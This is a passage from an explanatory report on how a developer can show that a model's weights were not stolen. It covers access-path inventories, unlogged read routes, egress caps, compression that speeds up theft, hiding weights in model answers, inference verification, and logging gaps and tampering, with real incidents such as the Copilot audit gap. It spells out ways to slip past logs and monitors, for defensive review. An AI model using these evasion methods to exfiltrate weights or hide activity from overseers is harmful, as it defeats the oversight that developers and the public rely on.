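If neither team can find the hard paths, the number of those paths doesn't affect the estimate. Both teams are likely to miss them when they start from the same incomplete document. For example, if both had started from a list of busy jobs, they would have missed a low-traffic checkpoint like OpenAI's, and their agreement would have been little evidence that they had found every path.

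Developers can reduce this problem by giving the teams different starting points. One might begin with storage bills and a search of the network, and the other with interviews and contracts. If the starting points differ too much, however, the formula overestimates the total. For example, if one team looks mainly at software and the other mainly at buildings and staff, their lists might have only 10 paths in common, and the formula would give a total of 120 even if the teams had found nearly every path. Different starting points are still worthwhile, because finding more paths matters more than estimating precisely how many are left. When two similar teams estimate that only 4 paths are missing, a reviewer should read this as "probably at least 4".

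The result feeds into the detection probability, c, whose first factor is the chance that a thief used a path on the list. If there are 50 paths, the list has 46, and a thief is equally likely to use any of them, that factor is 46/50, or 0.92. But a thief may prefer a path that nobody is watching. If each of the 4 missing paths is five times as likely to attract a thief as each listed one, the factor falls to

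$$\frac{46}{46 + 4 \times 5} \approx 0.70.$$

If there are really 80 paths, it is only about 0.58 even when the thief has no preference. A reviewer should try several totals, since the overlap between the teams' lists can't show which is right.

### Making completeness easier to prove

A critic could object that a developer can never prove its list of routes complete. If two teams look for more routes and find none, they may still have missed one, just as a search of the logs that finds nothing may have missed a theft. A third team could check the first two, but if it found nothing, it might have missed a route too.

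The objection is correct if the developer has to rule out every possible copy anywhere in the world. But the developer can reduce what it has to prove by controlling how people make copies. Similarly, an airline doesn't need to search the skies for unlisted flights, because its own staff decide which flights exist.

Much of RAND's advice would help a developer list every route to the weights. At the second security level, RAND recommends storing weights only on servers, never on laptops, and centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. It describes this centralisation as a prerequisite for many other controls. Researchers at that level may still make copies that nobody tracks. The third level keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and the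 developer records it. If these controls work, the record of approvals is a complete list of the full copies made since the controls took effect.

The fourth level adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave. RAND suggests hardware that caps the total output from the machines holding the weights at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the two-terabyte Atlas that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to send out a full copy over the network. RAND cautiously assumes that the useful part of a model may be ten times smaller, and sending that out would take two years. With such a cap, the reviewer only needs to check that the cap works, that it covers every connection, and that nobody carries out a disk, rather than identify every program inside the data center that can read the weights.

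Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion about governments that want to check each other's use of AI. They argue that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and then monitoring that data center closely.

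Centralising has drawbacks, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh them. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and others thought ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

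Even a developer that accepts the drawbacks of these controls can prove that its list of routes is complete only from the date the controls took effect. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make later theft harder, but they don't affect a copy that someone had already taken. They also don't protect copies held by partners or evaluators unless those organizations accept the same controls.

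A reviewer can therefore make the closed-world assumption for only part of the list. If the controls on Atlas's main data center took effect on 1 February and have passed testing, the reviewer can treat the list as complete for copies made there in March. But the reviewer still needs to ask an outside evaluator whether it has a copy, even if the list shows none there.

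## Routes that leave no entry in the log

A storage service records only the requests it receives, so its log has no entry for anyone who gets the weights another way. Even if the list of access paths is complete, this is a problem for the developer's second premise, which is that each of those paths creates a log entry when someone reads the weights.

### Reads that bypass the storage service

The storage service runs on a machine whose administrators can often read its disks directly. When they do, the service receives no request, so it writes no log entry. Encrypting the files helps only if those administrators can't also get the keys.

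Weights can also be copied from memory. A machine that serves Atlas to customers loads all 128 files when it starts, which leaves 128 ordinary entries in the storage log, and may then hold the weights in memory for weeks. If an administrator copies them from memory in the third week, the log has no entry for that day.

When a cloud partner or an outside evaluator holds a copy of the weights, any entries about access to that copy go into that organization's log. Even a perfect search of the developer's own log would not show whether that copy was stolen. To cover it, a reviewer also needs the other organization's log and has to check whether the five premises hold there.

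Once someone unplugs a disk holding the weights, the developer's software cannot record what happens to it. The log may show that the disk went offline, but it would show the same if the disk had failed.

The last class is the hardest to close, because a model on a public service sends out data all day by design. Someone who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers using steganography, the practice of hiding information in data that looks innocent. The service's records would show customers asking questions and getting replies.

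Even the ordinary route can be silent, since cloud storage may not log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that logging on.

| Route | What the developer's storage log contains | Other evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator reads a disk or memory directly | Nothing, or an earlier routine load | Checks on the machine's software, egress meter |
| Someone reads a partner's copy | Nothing | The partner's own logs and meters |
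| Someone carries out a disk | Nothing, or an apparent disk failure | Custody records |
| Weights leave inside the model's answers | An earlier routine load | Egress meter, checks on the answers |

### The Copilot audit gap

An access route can also fail to log activity that it is documented to log. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can open and summarize an organization's files. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system automatically logs people's interactions with Copilot once the organization enables auditing.

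On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives his account. Korman came across the problem while trying to produce log entries to test a product. He concluded that entries could go missing by accident, so even organizations with no malicious staff could have incomplete logs.

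Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the log empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports only that the entry lacked the file's name. If only the name was missing, a reviewer searching for reads of a particular file would still have found nothing, but a search for Copilot entries with no file named might have exposed the problem.

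According to Korman's account of its replies, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It said it would not give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier for a known security weakness, because customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to inform customers. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran its own test, and the audit record listed the files that Copilot had used.

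Korman objects that customers did need to know, since they may rely on older logs in an investigation or a lawsuit. For our purposes he is right, because a fix makes later entries complete but doesn't by itself show a reviewer which earlier ones are missing a file. Heise online reports that Michael Bargury, who co-founded an AI security company, had described the gap before Korman reported it, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. A customer with an empty result from the spring of 2025 couldn't tell from the log that it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

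### Making an entry on purpose

Staff can look for gaps like this by doing something that should create an entry and then checking whether it did. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test on a different Microsoft product, which organizations use to build AI agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the entries to arrive and then searched the log.

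Four kinds of event that Microsoft documented as logged were missing from the log. One was switching off an agent's own logging, including the record of its conversations. An intruder with the right role could therefore have turned off the agent's logging without the change being recorded.

Microsoft repaired the logging, and in October 2025 Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November two were missing again. Datadog kept reporting the problem, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce it.

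For Atlas, staff could place a harmless test file beside the weights, read it through every path on the list, and check that each read produces a log entry with every field filled in. Datadog's experience suggests repeating this often, and certainly after software updates, because a test that passes once may fail later. A single success isn't enough, since one of Datadog's events appeared on only some attempts.

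The test will also identify routes to the weights that leave no log entry. A developer can close some of these routes, but for the rest it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the read being logged.

### How long a theft over the network must take

Weights are large, and a copy that leaves over the network has to pass through the network's connections to the outside. A meter on those connections counts the data going out, whichever account sent it and whether or not the storage service recorded a read. If staff subtract the traffic they can account for, the remainder is the unexplained outflow, and

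$$\text{time needed} = \frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{unexplained outflow per day}}.$$

Copying out a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabyte a day takes 1,000 days, or 125 days if the thief first compresses it eightfold to 125 gigabytes. If a complete meter shows an unexplained outflow of 1 gigabyte a day, the reviewer can therefore rule out a full theft by that route within 90 days, even if the access log is worthless.

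This inference can fail if the meter misses any connection, including those staff use for backups and remote maintenance. It can also fail if the theft began before the 90 days. If the thief had already sent 40 gigabytes before the meter was installed, only 85 would remain, and the thief would finish with five days to spare. The safest start date for the count is the day the developer first had weights worth stealing.

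The calculation also rules out only the theft of a full copy. In 90 days, 90 gigabytes could leave. That is 72 percent of the compressed model, well above the 25 percent that RAND thinks may be dangerous for some models.

A cap on output, like the one RAND suggests, makes the argument easier than a meter does. The reviewer can work out in advance the minimum time a theft would take, instead of waiting for the meter's readings and then asking about each unexplained gigabyte.

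The eightfold compression is the weakest assumption in the example. At sixteenfold compression, the same model shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes, which an attacker could transfer out in 63 days, so the example no longer rules out theft within 90 days.

### How small a thief can make the model

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) examines how far a thief could shrink a model. Developers usually compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work well straight away. A thief can instead send out a badly damaged model and repair it afterwards with some further training, which costs far less than training a new one.

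The researchers tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion weights. They replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a shared list of typical groups, which cut storage from 16 bits per weight to about 1.15. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the original training data. After this training, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

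The repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights rather than from the extra training. When the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give.

The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Its results for larger models are less clear. A version with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training. At about 3 bits per weight, or fivefold compression, it scored 65.5 percent.

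The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion weights, might compress 160-fold. This estimate is based on how close the compressed weights were to the originals. The researchers didn't have the resources to fully evaluate the compressed model, so the paper doesn't show whether it would still be useful.

There is good evidence for about fourteenfold compression of one small model, but only a suggestion of much more for large ones. A reviewer trying to exclude a theft should still lean towards the higher figures, because too low a figure would lead them to rule out thefts that could have happened. Brown and colleagues also found that, within one family of models, the larger ones lost less accuracy in their weights when compressed, which suggests that frontier models may be easier to steal in compressed form.

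The paper then estimates how long it would take to steal a model by hiding its weights in its answers. It assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, on a server that the thief already controls. The thief receives answers through up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the output for hidden data. At these upper limits, text answers alone would carry 0.6 gigabytes of hidden data a day. The whole model would take 6,000 days, or about 188 days if compressed 32-fold. If each account also receives one image a day, the times fall to about 118 days uncompressed and less than 4 days compressed.

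Compression also makes it less likely that anyone notices in time. The paper assumes a fixed 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, which makes the probability of finishing undetected

$$(1-0.001)^T,$$

where *T* is the number of days. For text alone, compression raises this from about 0.25 percent to about 83 percent.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the assumptions favour the thief. The researchers call 32-fold compression extreme. They also acknowledge that a more active thief would be easier to detect than a fixed daily probability of detection implies, and that the defender might notice the computation needed to compress the weights on the hacked server.

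All of this hidden data travels in answers that customers requested, so the traffic looks explained. If staff subtract customer traffic from the meter's total, the unexplained outflow could be zero during a theft. They should instead count whatever part of the customer traffic could be carrying hidden data.

### Checking the answers against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that part small. A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the process and should get nearly the same answer.

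In the proposed system, a gateway logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server checks a random sample of the logged answers with a trusted copy of the model. If someone has altered an answer to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will differ from those the model should have produced.

The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. In the experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens undetermined. The checker has to allow for these differences, and a thief can hide data only at positions where the checker would accept more than one token. If it would accept either of two tokens, the thief can use the choice to send one bit.

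This allowed the researchers to calculate the most data that could leak without guessing what method a thief would use. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chats, using four open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they report that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's information capacity. If a one-terabyte model produces about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, a thief could hide less than 5 gigabytes in it each day, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

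That estimate assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the thief could shrink the model sixteenfold, the resulting 62.5 gigabytes would take only 12.5 days to send at 5 gigabytes a day. The two papers should be read together because compression can offset much of the 200-fold slowdown from checking the answers.

The paper also gives two different false-positive rates. The rate is below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. A developer considering the system would want to know which is correct, because someone has to deal with the false alarms.

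Rinberg and colleagues allow the thief to control the server that runs the model and to choose the questions and seeds. But much depends on their assumptions that the checking server is honest, that the thief can't predict which answers that server will check, and that nobody can tamper with the gateway's log unnoticed. They also assume that every answer leaves through the gateway and belongs to a recorded question. Their threat model excludes theft of hardware, uploads from an employee's laptop, and signals hidden in the timing of answers.

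The system therefore still relies on a complete log, but this log is easier to manage because all the answers pass through one gateway, whereas people and programs can read the weights in many places. The researchers also leave open how much a determined thief could gain by finding questions for which more tokens are acceptable, which can't be determined from ordinary chat prompts.

### Who says that they limit egress

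When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its model weights. These controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. Anthropic's accompanying report also lists two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve access.

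The announcement gives no rate, so an outsider can't calculate from it how long a theft would take. Anthropic wrote that it expected to eventually reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, which suggests that the limits weren't yet that low. Anthropic also reported that introducing the limits had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which a developer must know before it can call any outflow unexplained.

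A reviewer in 2026 should ask Anthropic, or any other developer that makes this claim, for the current rate limit, the connections it covers, its exceptions, and the date it took effect.

### Disks and machines

An egress meter can't detect someone carrying a drive out in a bag. To detect that, a developer needs custody records, which list every drive by serial number, along with who held it, where, and when it changed hands. Suppose suppliers have delivered 4,000 drives to Atlas's data center. Staff count 3,650 in the machines and have destruction certificates for another 340. The remaining ten drives are missing, which the storage log would not show.

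A physical count of drives is useful because it doesn't rely only on written records. It still misses a thief who copies a drive and puts it back, or who brings in a drive that was never on the list. The developer can reduce that risk by searching people at the door and disabling the ports that accept portable drives. Destruction certificates are also worth checking, since the firm that issues them could have kept a drive.

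If a stolen copy turns up, a hidden mark in the weights can help trace it by showing which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit message to one layer of a model, enough to identify when and where that copy was in use. They could still read the message without errors after further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark gives little reassurance while no copy has turned up, because a thief may keep the model private.

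Hardware attestation can help detect tampering by administrators who have access to the system beneath the storage service. As a machine starts, a chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with a key that the software can't read. The reviewer compares the signed hash with that of the approved software. The two wouldn't match if an administrator had installed a version of the storage service that skipped certain log entries, provided the hash covered that program.

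A related feature, secure boot, prevents unauthorized software from running. Brown and colleagues note that some NVIDIA chips have it, but not all servers running AI models use such features. Both features mainly establish what software a machine started with. They may miss changes made while the machine is running, and they don't help if the approved software already allows administrators to copy the memory.

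## Showing that logging never stopped and nothing was removed

The developer's third premise is the log's continuity, meaning that logging ran throughout March and the entries are still there, unaltered. This premise is false if the logger was off, if it dropped entries when there were too many to handle, if someone altered or deleted entries, or if entries expired before the review. Any of these failures can leave a log that looks like one from a month in which nothing suspicious happened.

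Developers sometimes offer an uptime figure as evidence of continuity. Suppose Atlas's developer reports that logging ran for 99.9 percent of a 90-day period. Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so logging was off for about 130 of them. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800 \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 13 minutes. The gaps therefore have room for nine full copies of a one-terabyte model, or four of the two-terabyte Atlas. Even 99.99 percent uptime would leave 13 minutes, almost enough for one copy of the smaller model.

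The 130 minutes don't have to be continuous. Each of Atlas's 128 files takes about 12.5 seconds to copy at that speed, so a thief can copy four in a one-minute gap and all of them in 32 such gaps. Logging only needs to be off while the thief moves the files to another machine inside the network. The thief can send them out of the network later, because the storage log wouldn't record that step.

### When the logger was off

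Engineers detect a stopped logger with heartbeats, entries that a system writes at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. With one heartbeat a minute, the log for March should contain 44,640 of them. If those from 02:10 to 02:40 on 12 March are missing, logging was probably off for about half an hour, and the reviewer should treat that period as unsearched.

Logging could also stop just after one heartbeat and resume just before the next, without any heartbeat going missing. That would leave time to copy all of Atlas twice if heartbeats are an hour apart, or to copy four files if they are a minute apart.

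A heartbeat written by the logging program shows that the program was running, but not that it was recording reads of the weights. A better heartbeat is a scheduled read of the harmless test file that staff keep beside the weights, because its entry goes through the same steps as an entry for a theft. This still wouldn't expose an intruder who changed the logging settings to exclude only the weight files, so staff also need to record changes to those settings in a separate system that the administrators who control them can't edit.

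Logging may be on for some kinds of events and off for others without anyone intending it. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from the security training organization SANS, describes five separate places where Microsoft 365 has logging settings. By default, one table that analysts search contains only about 40 percent of the activity in the main audit log, and nothing in the data indicates that the rest is missing.

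### Entries dropped under load

On 14 November 2024 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, failed to deliver about 55 percent of its customers' logs for roughly three and a half hours. Cloudflare (2024) explains that a bug produced a blank configuration file and engineers reverted the change in under five minutes. By then a safeguard had started forwarding logs for every customer, including those who hadn't asked for them. The system that holds logs before delivery needed about 40 times as many buffers as usual and stopped responding. Cloudflare had built protection against this kind of overload but hadn't configured it.

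Sequence numbers can expose such losses. The storage service numbers its entries in order, so if the first entry in March is number 812,001 and the last is 852,000, the log should contain 40,000 entries. If it contains 39,872, then 128 are missing, and the gaps in the numbering show where. The service has to assign each number when the event happens. If it numbers entries only on delivery, any it dropped earlier never get a number, and the sequence looks complete. Entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap, so detecting them requires a separate record of the last number.

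Lost log entries are more likely to hide a full copy of Atlas if the losses cluster. If a log loses 55 percent of its entries independently at random, about 58 of the copy's 128 entries should survive, and the chance of losing all of them is negligible. A reviewer would still find the account if the search includes accounts that read many of the files, not just those that read all 128. But if the log loses everything from one half hour, all 128 entries could disappear.

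Some logs aren't guaranteed to be complete. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers server access logs for its storage service, S3, but describes their delivery as "best-effort". Most requests produce a record, but a particular record may arrive late or never. AWS also warns in *Why didn't my Amazon S3 server access logs get delivered* that it might not log requests in the first hour after a customer turns the feature on. In *Logging options for Amazon S3*, it recommends a different service, CloudTrail, for recording what people do with individual files. A developer whose only evidence is a clean set of server access logs therefore can't assume that they include every request.

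### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of several weeks' security logs, which its customers use to look for intruders. The failure began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. Microsoft had changed its log-collection service to fix another problem, and the change triggered a bug in the monitoring agents that collect and upload log entries.

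Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* reprints Microsoft's explanation of how the log entries disappeared. The part of the agent that uploaded entries gradually stopped working, while the part that collected them kept storing them in a cache on the machine. Restarting the agent uploaded the cached entries. But if the cache filled up before a restart, the agent overwrote the oldest entries, and Microsoft couldn't recover them.

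Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Its engineers had a partial workaround in place by 19 September, which was to restart the agents periodically. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, from a company that sells log storage, gives dates for each product:

| Product | What was incomplete | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-in and activity logs | 5 September to 3 October |
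| Sentinel | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Signing logs | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Figures in reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

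Entra manages the accounts that people use to sign in. The loss also affected Purview and Defender for Cloud, two security products that receive Entra's entries.

A customer that found no suspicious sign-ins in these logs could no longer conclude that nobody had signed in with a stolen password. Microsoft told customers that the fault was unrelated to any security compromise, and Business Insider reported that there was no evidence of cyberattacks resulting from it. The cause may well have been innocent, but the lack of evidence of attacks is not very reassuring, because some of the entries that might have revealed one were missing.

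Customers also couldn't safely assume that their logs were complete if they hadn't heard from Microsoft. Microsoft said it had notified everyone affected, but Digitpatrox reported that the security expert Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies that were missing data and hadn't been notified.

A simple heartbeat might not have caught this fault, since the agents were still running and collecting entries. A heartbeat sent through the same upload as the entries would have stopped arriving. Comparing the logs with bills might also have failed. Microsoft undercharged for Trusted Signing, a service for signing software, because the signing logs were incomplete, so a customer's bill could have matched its log even though both were missing the same entries.

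### Entries altered or deleted

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to entries that the system has already written. The system computes a hash for each entry from the entry's own contents and the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n),$$

where $e_n$ is the nth entry, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the system joins the two pieces before hashing them. Suppose someone changes the account name in entry 20,000. Its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 20,001, and so on to the end of the log.

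An administrator who controls the log can get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 20,000 onwards, which produces a valid chain with a false entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design software, acknowledges this limit in its audit log. The log's hash chain can expose accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation helps against an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key.

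The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the developer's control. If an auditor received the hash of entry 40,000 on 31 March, and the log's entry 40,000 now has a different hash, someone has changed the log since then. The auditor should also record the number of entries, because if a thief deletes the last 200, the remaining 39,800 still form a valid chain, as does any log cut short at the end. *BioFirewall* makes the same point.

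How often the developer sends the hash also matters. Suppose it does so every hour. A thief starts copying Atlas at 03:05, finishes at 03:32, deletes the 128 entries and recomputes the chain by 03:55. At 04:00 the developer sends the auditor the hash of the cleaned log, and the auditor can compare it only with the hash from 03:00, which still matches. To prevent this, the developer has to send hashes every few seconds or, better, send a copy of each entry to an outside system as soon as it is written.

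According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), hash chains make it hard for an intruder to secretly change entries written before the break-in, a property researchers later formalized as forward integrity. This property doesn't protect later entries. An intruder who takes over the logging program at 01:50 and starts copying the weights at 02:00 may not need to delete anything, because they can stop the program from recording those reads.

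### Why a valid chain can still be missing a theft

If an administrator had copied the Atlas files straight from the disk in March, bypassing the storage service, the copying would have created no log entry. The log, its hashes and the auditor's copies of those hashes would be the same as if the copying had never happened, so a reviewer can't tell from the chain whether it did. For a theft that never produced an entry, a valid chain has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't change the odds that such a theft happened.

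Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity, which means that the recorded entries are unaltered, from completeness, which means that every event has an entry. Zhao proves in a formal model that auditors can't support claims of this kind unless they check completeness separately from integrity, and proposes checking completeness with a record that somebody else writes.

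In one of Zhao's invented cases, a firm says that a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. The auditor can't find an approval for one email in any surviving record, but the firm lost the approval log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao calls this case undecidable. The missing approval would count against the firm only if the log were complete for the period when someone could have given it. Atlas's developer needs a complete log for the same reason, although it wants to use the absence of suspicious entries to show that the weights were not stolen.

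*Hearsay* (2026) describes a way to compare an AI agent's software's own record with a ledger that the software can't edit. A separate process keeps the ledger, logging every request the software sends to the model and every reply. Items that appear only in the ledger are omissions, and items that appear only in the software's record are inventions or rewrites. The comparison follows fixed rules in both directions, because giving people the ledger to read did not improve their answers.

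For Atlas, a similar check could use the network equipment between the storage service and the rest of the data center. The 40,000 reads in March's log add up to about 624 terabytes. If the equipment counted 626, the extra two terabytes could be an unlogged copy of Atlas, but the addressing information that networks add to data could easily account for a difference of only 0.3 percent. The comparison is more useful hour by hour and machine by machine, where two terabytes would be a large share of the total. It would still not detect the removal of a physical disk.

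### Signed evidence of an empty hour

CloudTrail records the requests that people and programs make in an AWS customer's account. If the customer turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file every hour. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that the digest lists each log file from the past hour with its hash and includes the signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail signs every digest, so a reviewer can use AWS's public key to check that nobody has changed the digest.

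CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, with an empty list of log files. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes this as a way to "assert positively" that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period. An empty digest is much stronger evidence than an empty folder, which could equally mean that logging was off.

Suppose a backup of Atlas sits in an AWS account that nobody should have used in March. If the reviewer receives 744 digests, one for each hour of the month, and all of them are validly signed, linked and empty, that is good evidence that CloudTrail was running and had nothing to record. But an empty digest would be suspicious for the main storage, where staff and programs read the files about 54 times an hour.

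The reviewer first has to check what CloudTrail was set to record. If the customer hadn't turned on logging of individual file reads, someone could have copied the backup during an hour with an empty digest. Each digest also covers the log files CloudTrail delivered in that hour, and the events in them may have happened earlier. If processing delays hold up a log file, AWS lists it in a separate "backfill" digest. Before concluding that CloudTrail recorded no events from 02:00 to 03:00, the reviewer should therefore also check the following digests and any backfill digests.

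Stopping CloudTrail logging leaves traces. CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the command to stop. When logging restarts with validation on, the first new digest has blank fields for the previous digest's details. In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and back on at noon on 10 January, and CloudTrail never creates digests for log files from those eight days. The new chain of digests is valid by itself, so a reviewer should look for a starting digest in the middle of the period.

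Missing digests can also have innocent causes, such as a service disruption or wrong permissions on the storage. AWS then tries to deliver them later. Until they arrive, the chain may look broken, and the reviewer can't verify the hours they cover.

AWS provides a command that starts with the newest digest and works backwards, checking each signature and hash and reporting any period it can't validate. According to AWS, the command checks only log files that the digests name, and only in their original storage location, so it can't check downloaded copies. An outside reviewer who receives an export therefore needs either access to the original storage or a separate checking tool.

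All of this assumes that AWS is honest. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that this assumption fails when the company running the log is a party to the dispute. A developer that trains models in its own data centers and signs its own digests is such a party, so its signatures give an outsider weaker evidence than an independent cloud company's would.

### Entries that expired before the review

Developers delete old log entries to save money. Mitiga, which has an interest in selling longer storage, reports that companies typically keep entries for no more than 30 to 90 days in the systems they search for security events. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft raised the default retention period for one of its audit logs from 90 to 180 days after criticism over a 2023 break-in by Chinese hackers.

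Suppose Atlas's developer keeps log entries for 180 days and the review takes place on 1 October. The oldest surviving entries are from 4 April, so a search for thefts in March will find nothing even if one occurred. To find such gaps, the reviewer should ask for each log's retention period, work out the oldest date the log should contain, and compare that with its oldest entry. If the log should begin on 4 April but begins on 20 April, expiry doesn't explain the missing 16 days. The auditor should keep the hash of the last expired entry so that the reviewer can still check where the surviving chain begins.

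Digest files are worth keeping longer than the logs. An empty digest is just as useful after the logs are deleted, because there were no entries to lose. A digest that lists a deleted log file shows only that the file existed.

If a vendor discloses a logging fault late, customers may already have deleted the entries they need to check. Some Entra sign-in entries failed to reach Defender for Cloud Apps, another Microsoft security product, from 17 February to 17 November 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). The entries were still available in Entra itself, so customers could repeat their searches there. But Microsoft didn't disclose the fault until 16 March 2026. By then, a customer that kept Entra's entries for 180 days would have had only those from 17 September onwards, which cover two of the nine months.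 Once a developer expects a review, it should stop deleting entries.

### Why gaps can't be assumed random

If a thief's timing is unrelated to the gaps in logging, 99.9 percent uptime means that a theft has at most a 0.1 percent chance of falling entirely within them. The third factor in the detection probability, c, is therefore at least 0.999.

But a thief may choose when to copy the weights. An insider can wait for scheduled maintenance, and an intruder with an administrator's account can stop the logger. On a system like Microsoft's, a thief who blocked the upload could create enough harmless activity to overwrite the entries that show the theft. If 30 percent of thieves can copy the weights during a gap, the third factor falls to 0.7 × 0.999, or about 0.70. With the other four factors at 0.9, this lowers c from about 0.66 to 0.46, although uptime is still 99.9 percent.

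A reviewer should therefore ask for the start, end and cause of each gap instead of a percentage. Suppose the 130 minutes consist of twelve gaps. Eleven match scheduled updates that interrupted logging on many systems at once. The twelfth, which nobody can explain, lasted 14 minutes and affected only the storage service that holds Atlas. That was long enough to copy 67 of the 128 files, about half the model, which may be enough to be dangerous.

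The reviewer can treat an unexplained gap as a suspicious entry. This raises c, because the reviewer will notice some thieves who stop the logger. It also raises f, the chance of an uncleared false alarm, because staff can't always explain an ordinary crash. An insider could have known about the eleven scheduled gaps, so the reviewer also has to check those against other evidence, such as the egress meter's readings for the same minutes. The developer can make future gaps less worrying by ensuring that nobody who can stop the logger can also read the weights. A thief would then need a second person's help, or a second stolen account, to stop the logger and steal the weights during the gap.

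## Entries that look ordinary

Suppose Atlas's developer has listed every access path, each path writes entries to the log, and no entries from March are missing. Any theft that month would then have left entries. The developer's fourth premise is that those entries would look suspicious, and its fifth is that the reviewer searched all of them.

The March log contains 40,000 reads. Loading the whole model takes 128 reads, so this is about 312 loads, or ten a day. A careful thief can copy the weights during one of these loads. For example, an engineer who runs tests could add a line to a scheduled test so that the test machine loads Atlas as usual and then writes the weights to a second disk. The test would have run anyway, so no search of the storage log can reveal the theft. The reviewer would have to examine the test's code or the machine that ran it.

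A thief who uses a stolen password or starts a separate job leaves extra entries in the log. A reviewer can find these entries only with a baseline, a description of normal use to compare them with.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest check compares the log with a list of approved accounts, but it finds only accounts that aren't on the list. A reviewer can instead compare each account with its own past activity. If a researcher usually loads Atlas twice a month and loads it nine times in March, the increase stands out. But if the researcher has been copying models for a year, the past activity already includes the copying, so more of it in March may not stand out.

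Comparing people who do the same job avoids this problem if enough people do that job. If only three people maintain the backups, and each works differently, there is no typical pattern to compare a thief's activity with.

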